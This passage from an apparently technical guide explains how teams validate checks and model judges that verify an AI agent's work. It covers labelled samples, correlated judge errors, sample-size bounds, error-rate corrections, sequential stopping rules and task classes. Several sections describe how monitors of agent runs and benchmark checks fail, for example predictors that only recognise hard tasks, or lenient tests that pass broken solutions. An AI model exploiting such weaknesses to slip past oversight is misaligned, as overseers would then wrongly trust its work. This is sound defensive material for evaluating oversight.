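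A check that misses obvious planted errors isn't fit for use. But a check that catches them all may still miss the errors the agent makes, so planted errors are better for rejecting a check than for showing that it works. Planting the agent's own past mistakes should reduce this problem, since those at least began as natural errors.

### Outcomes observed later

A team can also let the agent act on the check's passes and count how many turn out badly. This estimates how reliable a pass is under real conditions, and it can expose requirements that nobody wrote down, such as when a customer complains about receiving somebody else's invoices.

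However, work that the check stopped has no outcome. Suppose a check flags 200 of 1,000 merge scripts, the other 800 run, and 80 of those do damage. The familiar verifier would produce this record if the agent were wrong 20% of the time. A check that flags 200 scripts at random would produce the same record if the agent were wrong only 10% of the time. Removing the familiar verifier would double the share of bad merges, but removing the random check would not change it. To tell which kind of check it has, the team has to find out what the flagged scripts would have done, for instance by running a random sample of them on a copy of the database.

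Outcomes can also be slow to appear. If the agent merges two customers who share a name, months may pass before anyone notices the mistake. If half of the 80 bad merges go unnoticed, the passes look 95% reliable instead of 90%.

Yin separates a record that somebody authorised an action, a record that the action took place, and evidence that the result is correct. An agent's log typically holds approvals and successful runs, but neither shows that the agent merged the right records. Outcomes are also known too late to justify the first irreversible action.

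### Benchmark scores from similar tasks

A published benchmark measures a verifier's error rates on other people's tasks and other solvers' outputs, so those rates may not hold for the team's own tasks and agent. It also doesn't measure how often the team's own agent makes errors.

*VerifierBench* shows that the share of valid solutions a check accepts can vary widely by type of task, even within one benchmark. On average, programs that 19 models wrote accepted 79.2% of valid solutions when checking an agent's tool calls, 40.2% when checking software changes, and 27.7% when checking changes an agent made to the state of a system, such as a customer database. The merge script resembles this last type of task.

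A score also depends on the *harness*, the software that runs the model and manages its tools. *VerifierBench* rescales balanced accuracy so that a program that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. It tested two models in a common harness and in their developers' own harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in the common harness and 66.2 in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6-sol scored 52.9 in the common harness and 26.2 in Codex. The reasoning settings also differed, so the harness may not explain the whole change.

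Zhang and colleagues compared seven standard harnesses on τ²-bench using the same model. Agreement between the generated checks and the official verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's good score is therefore a reason to try it as a verifier, but the team still has to test the setup it will use.

### Agreement among several verifiers

If three verifiers all pass the merge script, whether their results count as three separate pieces of evidence depends on how often they make the same mistake. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that each verifier detects 60% of the wrong outputs and passes 90% of the correct ones.

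Suppose three verifiers each miss 80 of 200 wrong outputs, or 40%. If their errors are independent, all three pass a wrong output with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. But if 60 of the 200 wrong outputs contain a misreading that all three verifiers share, all three pass at least those 60, or 30%, even though each verifier still misses 80 in total.

| | One verifier passes | Three pass, independent errors | Three pass, shared misreading |
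|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 720 of 800 | 583 of 800 | 583 of 800 |
| Wrong outputs | 80 of 200 | 13 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| **Pass reliability** | **90%** | **98%** | **91%** |

With the shared misreading, requiring unanimous agreement makes a pass about one percentage point more reliable and holds back 217 correct outputs instead of 80. If the decision requires 95% reliability, an agent that assumed independence would act when it shouldn't.

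Strong models from different companies share many of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs, and each was right 91–93% of the time. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, so when one was wrong, another was wrong too about 60% of the time. If three judges with an 8% error rate made independent errors, their majority vote would be wrong on 1.8% of pairs. The actual majority vote was wrong on 6.7%, which is hardly better than a single judge.

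Researchers often express this loss as an *effective number* of independent judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The correlation among the three models was 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that this figure summarises the loss of information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. On a second set of 300 pairs, about the safety of responses, the three models averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%.

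Adding more judges doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. Together, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

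Some of those 51 may be disputable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and took the majority view of 100 annotators as correct. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are also old, but the newer models that Hossain and colleagues tested shared more of their errors.

In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel. But *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found that a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed every individual judge, even though the 21 were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. A panel can therefore be useful even when its members overlap heavily, but their unanimous agreement doesn't make a verdict nearly certain.

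It is less clear whether picking verifiers from different developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, where the correlation was 0.42 across developers and 0.40 among three versions of Gemini.

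Mixing strong and weak models reduced the overlap, since the correlation between the leading models and the small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised majority accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%, which is still below the three-model panel's 93.3%. Adding verifiers with independent errors helps little if they make too many errors.

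The overlap may also grow as models improve. A fair measure of it has to account for accuracy, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduces a measure that subtracts this chance agreement and considers which wrong answer each model tends to give. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

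Like Lu and colleagues, they found that judges favour models that resemble them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%. The bias remained after they controlled for accuracy, but these are correlations on exam questions, so they don't establish that similarity causes the bias.

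A team doesn't need to establish whether three verifiers are independent if it treats "all three pass" as the verdict of a single verifier and labels a sample of the outputs that get that verdict. Even without labels, if one verifier passes an output and another flags it, one of them is wrong, and a person can look at that output first.

### The verifier's stated confidence

Many verifiers attach a number to their verdict, such as "95% confident". If about 95% of the outputs with that number are correct, the verifier is *calibrated*, and the agent can compare the number directly with its threshold. Only labelled cases can establish this. The number comes from the same reasoning as the verdict, so a verifier that has misread the request may still report high confidence.

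In the earlier case, a bad merge does nine times as much harm as a good one does good. If an agent acts on passes marked "95%" and only 80% of them are correct, it loses as much per merge, on average, as a good merge gains.

Yin gave a model ten difficult fictional medical cases, and its answers were acceptable on eight. In both failures, it drew a confident conclusion from too little evidence, such as a diagnosis at 0.7 confidence with no laboratory results. Ten cases are too few to show how common this error is. But Jiang and colleagues (2025), cited by Kohli, found that model judges were poorly calibrated on items where people disagree, which is where an accurate confidence score would be most useful.

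### Who checks the reference labels

Labelled samples and benchmark scores depend on reference labels, which can also be wrong. Suppose a check passes 800 scripts, 80 of which are bad, so its true pass reliability is 90%. If a quarter of the bad scripts are labelled good, the measured reliability is 92.5%, and a team may trust a check that it shouldn't. If instead a tenth of the 720 good scripts are labelled bad, the measured reliability is 81%, and the team may discard a useful check.

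Coding benchmarks show how hard it is to produce good labels. Zhang and colleagues recount that in 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. The developers flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. In all, the screening discarded 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder. A year later, other researchers found that 26 of those 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches. SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have since had similar outside audits and repairs.

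Zhang and colleagues then audited the official checks of six agent benchmarks by running them on attempts whose correctness they had established separately. In Agents' Last Exam, the checks for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong attempt or rejected a correct one. One check gave full marks to a data-processing job that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". In DeepSWE, the checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with a piece removed. MCP-Atlas uses a language model as its judge, and on 72 of 500 tasks the judge gave different verdicts when given the same answer twice.

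Most of the defects found made the official checks too lenient, partly because of the method. On DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, nearly all the attempts were damaged solutions, so the audit could hardly have found tests that were too strict. The evidence from Agents' Last Exam is better because the researchers looked for both faults. Of the suspected defects that survived an attempt to refute them, 91 made the checks too lenient and 29 made them too strict, though the researchers confirmed only some of them by running an attempt.

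Checks that models write tend to fail in the opposite direction. In *VerifierBench*, the 19 models' programs rejected 79.2–96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1–70.2% of valid ones. On Terminal-Bench, programs from Veritas, a system designed to generate checks, accepted just 45% of the reference solutions. A lenient official test can make a properly strict program look wrong, but it can't explain this result, since the reference solutions were supposed to pass. (Three researchers worked on both studies, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence either.)

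When a checking program rejects correct solutions, the cause is often a condition that the task never imposed. In one banking task, GPT-6-astra wrote a program with a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions. *VerifierBench* examines 16 such programs. In half of the cases, the model had tested its program only on solutions that the mistaken condition allowed. In the other half, none of the model's tests had shown a correct solution passing. The researchers picked these 16 to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common either fault is. But a model's tests of its own checking program are poor evidence that the program is right.

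Both research groups screened their reference labels before using them. They confirmed that the official check accepted a correct solution and rejected an empty one, and on some benchmarks they repeated runs to see whether the verdict changed. They also deleted one condition at a time from the official check to see whether any test case exposed the deletion. *VerifierBench* dropped 45 of its 267 original tasks because of confirmed defects. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of which were dropped because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

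People then have to settle the cases where the labels and the official check disagree. Human labels need the same scrutiny, since a human reviewer had already missed one of the overconfident diagnoses in Yin's medical test. A team should also re-examine a random sample of the agreements, because a verifier and a reference that make the same mistake will agree. This review should use a source that doesn't share the assumptions of either. For the merge script, that could mean asking some customers whether both records are theirs.

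### What each kind of evidence can justify

A team can combine these kinds of evidence, for example by using planted errors to discard weak checks before paying for labels. The table gives the strongest conclusion each kind can support on its own.

| Evidence | What it estimates | Decision it can support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from construction | Error rates for the formalised requirement only | Acting on a pass, even irreversibly, if that requirement is all that matters and the check runs as designed |
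| Labelled sample of the agent's own outputs | Base error rate, both verifier rates and pass reliability | Acting on a pass or skipping a review within the task class, if the sample is large enough for the threshold |
| Planted errors | Detection rate for errors of that kind | Rejecting a check that misses them |
| Outcomes observed later | Pass reliability of the work that went ahead | Continuing to act on passes where mistakes surface quickly and are cheap to undo |
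| Benchmark scores | Verifier rates on other people's tasks | Choosing which checks to validate first |
| Agreement among verifiers, without labels | No error rate | Sending outputs on which they disagree to a reviewer |
| Stated confidence, without labels | No error rate | Choosing which outputs a reviewer sees first |

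## How many cases are needed, with one validation worked through

Suppose an agent matches supplier invoices to purchase orders, and 10% of its matches are wrong. The company wants to pay invoices without human review when their matches pass a check, provided that at most 2% of those matches are wrong. (Under the threshold rule, this limit is appropriate when a wrong payment costs 49 times what a correct one saves.) The team can use a labelled sample to test whether a check meets the limit. The sample size it needs depends on which outputs it labels and how many errors it expects to find.

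### Which outputs to label

The limit applies to the share of passes that are wrong, so the team only needs to label a random sample of passes. The error detection rate is harder to measure because it can only be measured on wrong outputs, and a good solver produces few of them. A random sample of 300 matches would contain about 30 wrong ones. If the check flagged 27 of those, its measured detection rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 76%. At 76%, with 90% of correct matches passing, 2.9% of passes would be wrong, which is over the limit. If the agent were wrong only 1% of the time, the team would have to label about 3,000 matches to find 30 wrong ones. The detection rate is still useful for comparing checks and for predicting how a change in the base error rate would affect the share of passes that are wrong.

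### Samples without errors

If a share *t* of all passes is wrong, a random sample of *n* passes contains no errors with probability (1 − *t*)^*n*. The team wants a check that bad to get through its test at most 5% of the time, so it needs

$$(1-t)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-t)}$$

| Claim: at most this share of passes is wrong | Passes needed, with no errors among them |
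|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gets the same figure of 299 for tests of whether a model produces harmful output. In general, *n* error-free cases support a limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this approximation to a program allowed to fail at most once in a billion runs. Establishing that limit would take about three billion runs without a failure. No team will label that many cases, so a claim of that kind has to rest on how the check is built.

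The 5% is a limit on how often the test would approve a check whose passes are wrong at exactly the rate *t*. It is not the chance that a check which clears the test is bad. The figure is a convention. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates policies trained by reinforcement learning, uses a 10% limit instead, which reduces the number of cases needed from 59 to 45.

### Samples that contain errors

A sample with a few errors can still establish a limit if it is large enough. The standard method is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. If *k* of *n* passes are wrong, the upper bound *u* is the error rate at which a sample would contain *k* or fewer errors only 5% of the time:

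$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=0.05$$

Auditors who sample a company's transactions look these bounds up in tables. In McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from an American Institute of Certified Public Accountants guide, 150 items with no errors give an upper limit of 2.0% on the error rate. One error raises the limit to 3.2%, and two raise it to 4.2%. A sample of 500 with four errors gives 1.9%, slightly lower than the limit for 150 with none.

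The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, doesn't work here. With no errors in the sample, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives a range from 0% to 0%, even though 149 cases can't prove that the check is perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the formula for samples of fewer than a few hundred.

The team has to fix the sample size and the number of errors it will allow before it starts labelling. Suppose it plans for 149 error-free passes, finds one error, and decides to continue to 236, the right size for a plan that allowed one error from the start. Because the check could be approved at either size, one whose passes are wrong 2% of the time would be approved 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Each further extension would raise that rate. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues,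 2026) warns that in tests of dangerous capabilities, too, an acceptance rule chosen after seeing results needs its own calculation.

### Mistakes that make the evidence look stronger than it is

Many checks produce a score, and the team chooses the cut-off for a pass. The team should choose the cut-off on one set of cases and measure accuracy on another. If it uses the same cases for both, the result can be meaningless, because a cut-off just above the highest-scoring wrong match leaves no errors among the passes in that sample, however poor the check is.

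Trying many checks and reporting the best has a similar effect. If 20 checks each have exactly 2% of their passes wrong, and each is tested on its own 149 passes, any one check has about a 5% chance of getting an error-free sample, but the chance that at least one of the 20 gets one is 64%. The team can fix this by testing the best check on fresh cases, or by dividing the 5% risk by 20, which raises the requirement from 149 passes per check to 297.

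Counting repeated runs as separate cases is probably the easiest of these mistakes to make with agents, because running a task again costs so much less than finding a new one. Thirty tasks run five times each give 150 passes, but an agent that misreads a task once will often misread it again. *GYROval* (2026) gives the usual correction from survey statistics, the *design effect*:

$$\text{design effect} = 1+\rho\,(m-1)$$

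Here *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 150 passes give about as much information as 50 independent ones.

Related questions cause the same problem even without repeated runs. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) looked at DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that share a passage made the standard error about three times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions. For the invoice agent, invoices from the same supplier might be related in the same way. If one supplier's unusual layout confuses both the agent and the check, errors on 200 of its invoices may amount to a single mistake.

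Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles this by resampling whole groups instead of single cases. But that can't help when the sample has no errors, because every resample will also have none, and there is no way to estimate from the data how strongly errors cluster. It is safer to spread the sample over as many suppliers as possible and count each task once. Repeated runs can still make the estimate for each task more precise, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, a second run per question reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and the most that any number of runs can reduce it is two-thirds.

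### Correcting for a check's known errors

Once a team has measured a check, it can use the verdicts to estimate how often the agent is wrong, without labelling new cases. With *e*, *d* and *c* as before, the share of outputs that pass is *s* = (1 − *e*)*c* + *e*(1 − *d*), the formula used earlier for retries. Solving it for the share of correct outputs gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

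$$1-e=\frac{s+d-1}{c+d-1}$$

Suppose the company's check detects 90% of wrong matches and passes 90% of correct ones. If 82% of matches pass, the formula gives (0.82 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.90, so 90% of the matches are correct. If only 75% pass the following month, the formula gives about 81% correct. In that case, 2.5% of the matches that pass would be wrong, and the company should stop paying those matches automatically.

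That conclusion assumes the check's two rates haven't changed. A new invoice layout might have made the check reject more correct matches while the agent remained as accurate as before. If *c* had fallen from 90% to about 82%, the pass rate would also be 75%, but only 1.3% of passes would be wrong. The pass rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so a sudden change in it is a reason to label a new sample.

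*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that judge answers. The paper shows that the correction remains unbiased when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's rates stay the same. It also gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in those rates. For a judge with a detection rate of 70% and a correct-pass rate of 90%, where 30% of answers pass, about 200 labelled cases narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points.

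They also asked whether a team would do better to use its labels to estimate accuracy directly. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, direct labelling was more precise than the correction for all seven judges tested. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to make the correction more precise. The correction's advantage is greatest when about half of the answers are correct, so it is better suited to tracking an agent's error rate than to proving that 98% of its accepted work is right.

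The formula divides by *c* + *d* − 1, which is near zero for a weak check, so small measurement errors can cause huge errors in the corrected rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, estimated the judge's rate for films outside the catalogue from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which people found 23 defects. If a check passes everything, *c* + *d* − 1 is zero and the corrected rate can't be calculated.

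Correcting for a judge's errors can work well when the judge is good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper make the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction shifted the study's estimates but did not change its conclusions.

Using one set of measured rates for several solvers is riskier. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The value of *c* + *d* − 1 was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. A company that replaces its agent should therefore measure the check's rates again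 before correcting any scores.

Mistakes in the reference labels matter more when the limit is small. If the labeller marks 1% of correct passes as wrong, a check whose passes are wrong 1.2% of the time will appear to exceed the 2% limit. The Rogan–Gladen estimator could correct this on average, but it's simpler to have a second person re-examine every match marked wrong, since there will be few of them.

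### Testing while the agent is still working

Some verifiers score each step instead of the finished output, so that a team can stop a failing run early. Each step adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of successful runs would be stopped.

*Sequential testing* controls the error rate over the whole run. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) turn any verifier's scores into a stopping rule that does this. They split a set of past runs, labelled by whether the final output was correct, into two halves. On one half, they train a simple statistical model to estimate, after each step, how much more likely the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one. On the other half, they record the highest ratio reached in each successful run and set the alarm level high enough that few successful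 runs would reach it.

The team chooses two numbers, α and δ. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the alarm level lets through no more than a share α of false alarms among successful runs, at any step. It assumes that future runs resemble the labelled ones. The half used to set the alarm level must contain at least

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

successful runs. This is the zero-error formula again, so 5% for both numbers requires 59. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm. In the experiments a few hundred labelled runs were enough for good results, while with 100 the results varied more.

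Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method with three agents on six sets of mathematics problems and questions. The results below are for HotpotQA, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%.

| Stopping rule | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score with a corrected alarm level | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The raw score caught the most failures but exceeded the limit. Correcting only its alarm level kept it within the limit but missed most failures, so modelling the whole sequence of scores helped. On MATH, a set of competition problems, stopping runs early kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while generating 84% as much text.

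However, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A rule that never stops a run has no false alarms but misses every error. In the HotpotQA test, 22% of failing runs went through. If 40% of an agent's runs failed and the rates stayed the same, about 18% of the runs that went through would be wrong. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a team can swap the roles of success and failure to limit missed errors instead. This requires labelled failures, which are scarce for a good agent. Even then, the guarantee would limit the share of failing runs that go through, while the company's 2% limit applies to the share of runs going through that are wrong, so the company would still have to sample those runs.

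### Planning the invoice test

The company is considering two checks. In the first, the agent reviews its own match. In the second, a program compares the supplier, order number, quantities and amounts on the invoice with those on the order. Suppose the checks' true rates, which the company doesn't know, give these results per 1,000 matches.

| | Self-critique | Coded check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches passed | 810 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
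| Wrong matches passed | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| **Share of passes that are wrong** | **4.7%** | **1.2%** |

Only the coded check meets the 2% limit. The smallest test that could establish this is 149 passes with no errors. Self-critique would clear this test less than once in a thousand attempts, so the test reliably excludes it. But the coded check would clear it only 16% of the time, because a sample of 149 contains nearly two of its errors on average. If the company took a single error as proof that the check was inadequate, it would probably reject one that is good enough.

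Manufacturers have the same problem when they inspect a sample to decide whether to accept a shipment. *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes one solution, which is to specify how often the plan should accept goods at two defect rates, then solve for the sample size and the number of defects allowed. Here, the company wants to accept a check at most 5% of the time if 2% of its passes are wrong, and about 80% of the time if 1.2% are wrong.

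| Errors allowed | Passes to label | Chance that the coded check succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 16% |
| 5 | 523 | 39% |
| 10 | 845 | 54% |
| 23 | 1,625 | 80% |

The last plan meets both requirements but needs 11 times as many labels as the first, because 1.2% and 2% are hard to tell apart. The agent has to produce about 1,980 matches to get 1,625 passes, and labeling those passes at three minutes each takes about 81 hours.

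Much of that work may not be extra, because people have to review the matches before payment anyway until the company has validated a check. Their decisions can serve as labels if they judge each match without seeing the check's verdict. At 500 invoices a month, the sample would be complete in about four months. The company can stop sooner if the 24th error appears, because the check can then no longer meet the plan's requirement. With self-critique, that would happen after about 510 passes.

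### What to do with the result

Suppose the company labels 1,625 matches that the coded check passed and finds 18 errors. The observed error rate is 1.1% and the exact upper bound is 1.6%, so the company can pay passed matches automatically. A person should still review the flagged matches, because half of the 180 flagged per 1,000 are correct and should be paid.

Suppose the company finds 30 errors instead. The observed rate of 1.8% is under the limit, but the upper bound is 2.5%, so the company hasn't shown that the true rate is under the limit. It can keep sending every pass to a person, which is sensible if the volume is small or the reviews are cheap. It can't repeat the same test until it succeeds, because each repeat makes a bad check more likely to be accepted.

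The company may find a narrower use by looking at where the errors occurred. For example, 22 of the 30 errors might be among 250 invoices that cover several orders, and 8 among the 1,375 that cover one. Automatic payment for single-order invoices then looks safe, with an observed error rate of 0.6%. But the company chose that group because it had few errors in this sample, so a new sample is needed to confirm the result. If the true rate is 0.6%, the plan that checks 523 passes and allows up to five errors would succeed about 91% of the time.

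Improving the check may help more than enlarging the test. Suppose the missed errors mostly involve orders delivered in parts, and a rule that tracks the quantity still outstanding raises the detection rate from 90% to 97%. About 0.4% of passes would then be wrong. The company would again need fresh cases, since it designed the rule around the old errors. Finding at most two errors in 313 passes would establish the 2% limit, and the improved check would have an 89% chance of meeting that standard, which is higher than the original check's chance with 1,625 passes.

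## Which tasks a validation covers, and when it has to be repeated

Suppose the invoice company completes its test and starts paying single-order invoices automatically. A new foreign supplier then sends an invoice with one order number, forty lines and prices in two currencies. This invoice qualifies for automatic payment because it covers a single order, but the labelled sample may have contained nothing like it.

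### Drawing the boundary of a task class

The tasks in a class should be alike in how often the agent gets them wrong and how often the check detects the errors. Subject and form of output matter because a check may be much more accurate on some answers than on others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that programs comparing answers with a key accept 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science. One such program accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, a boundary that nobody would guess from the tasks.

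Verifiers pass a smaller share of correct answers as problems get harder, but Zhou and colleagues found no clear trend in how well they detect errors. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Task length also matters, because an agent has twenty times as many chances to make a mistake on a forty-line invoice as on a two-line one.

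The definition of a class should also name the solver and its tools and state what counts as an error. The solver and tools determine which mistakes occur. If the labellers ignored tax codes, the result doesn't cover tax codes. A check can also be better at catching some types of error than others. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest general judge in its tests, came last at spotting omissions, while the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, tied for first. The omission scores were close and came from only 50 items, but the pattern appeared with flawed answers from two different models.

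### Broad classes and narrow ones

Suppose a check passes 1,000 outputs, 900 from easy cases and 100 from hard ones. If a wrong output does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent needs more than 95% of the passed outputs to be correct.

| | Passes | Correct | Pass reliability | Total gain from acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 900 | 882 | 98% | 540*B* |
| Hard cases | 100 | 70 | 70% | −500*B* |
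| **All cases** | **1,000** | **952** | **95.2%** | **40*B*** |

The pooled figure just clears the threshold, so an agent that relied on it would act on every pass. It would be wrong on 30% of the hard cases, and those mistakes would cancel nearly all the gain from the easy ones. The pooled figure also depends on the share of hard cases. If they rose to 200 of every 1,000 passes, it would fall to 92.4% even if the check worked as well as before on each kind of case.

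Splitting the tasks into many classes avoids this but takes more labels. A 2% limit requires at least 149 labelled passes per class, so 20 classes would need at least 2,980. A class that produces ten passes a month would take about 15 months to supply 149.

A reasonable compromise is to split tasks only where there is reason to expect different error rates, then sort the errors in the sample to see whether the team missed a split. A random sample of 300 passes from the example would contain about 30 hard cases with nine errors, and 270 easy cases with five. Nine errors in 30 gives only a rough estimate, consistent with a true rate from 15% to 49%, but it is enough reason to stop the agent from acting on hard cases.

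### Checks that only recognise hard tasks

A verifier can score well across a mix of easy and hard tasks by recognising which tasks are hard, even if it can't tell a right output from a wrong one. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, imagine an agent that succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Suppose a verifier passes every output on an easy task and flags every output on a hard one. It detects 90% of errors and passes 90% of correct outputs, and 90% of the outputs it passes are correct. But if the team uses it only on easy tasks, it detects no errors.

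Such a verifier is also a poor way to decide when to retry. It flags failed attempts on hard tasks, where a retry works only 10% of the time, but accepts failed attempts on easy tasks, where a retry would work 90% of the time.

Monitors that predict whether an agent's run will fail seem to have much the same weakness. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, using two repair tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor scores every run by its task's failure rate, without looking at the run. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed run and a successful one, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its AUROC is 0.90. Within either task, it gives every run the same score, so its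 AUROC is 0.50.

The *within-task test* therefore compares failed runs only with successful runs of the same task by the same agent. If *w* is the share of all pairs that come from the same task and agent, then

$$\text{pooled AUROC} = w \times \text{within-task AUROC} + (1-w)\times \text{AUROC across tasks and agents}$$

In the collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, *w* was less than 0.07%, so the pooled score barely depended on whether a predictor could distinguish between runs of the same task. The table shows their results for 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models.

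| Information the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task, ignoring the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns of the run | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 even after 20 turns. Failures were generally harder to predict for more capable agents. In a replay of recorded runs, stopping bad runs early became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the computing budget, but early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55.

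Shi and Assunção found a similar pattern in seven recent models that each attempted 500 software issues once. A score based only on how many of 16 other models failed an issue reached 0.92, while predictors that read the run reached about 0.62. With one attempt per model, they could compare runs of an issue only across models, and a predictor could do well on such pairs by identifying the weaker model. They therefore separately tested pairs in which the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded. The predictors scored about 0.42 on these pairs, worse than guessing, which suggests that the predictors had learned to identify the model.

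The two studies share an author, and Shi and Assunção's predictors were fairly simple. Both studies concern monitors that read an agent's run, so a verifier that executes the finished work may do much better. In a pilot with older models, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between runs of the same model on the same issue, which a better check might detect. Still, difficulty may help explain why the critic had a high AUROC but poor results in *The Intervention Paradox*.

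A team can apply the same test to a verifier of finished outputs. The team runs the agent several times on each task, keeps the tasks that produced both right and wrong outputs, and compares how often the verifier passes the right outputs with how often it passes the wrong ones. Ruling out a weak ability to tell them apart takes a lot of data. Even with 142 such tasks and ten attempts at each, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could reliably detect a within-task AUROC only if it was above about 0.55.

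### Changes that can void a result

A validation applies only to the combination of solver, verifier, tools, tasks and requirements that the team tested. Some changes to that combination invalidate all of the old labels, while others let the team reuse them.

| Change | Why the old figure may be wrong | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| New solver | It makes errors at a different rate, and they may be harder to detect | Labels for the new solver's outputs |
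| New verifier, prompt or settings | Both verifier rates can change | The new verdicts on stored outputs, with labels for any that only the new verifier passes |
| New tools | The agent can make new kinds of error | Labels for outputs produced with the new tools |
| Different mix of tasks | Weak classes may carry more weight | The old class figures with new weights, if the classes are narrow enough |
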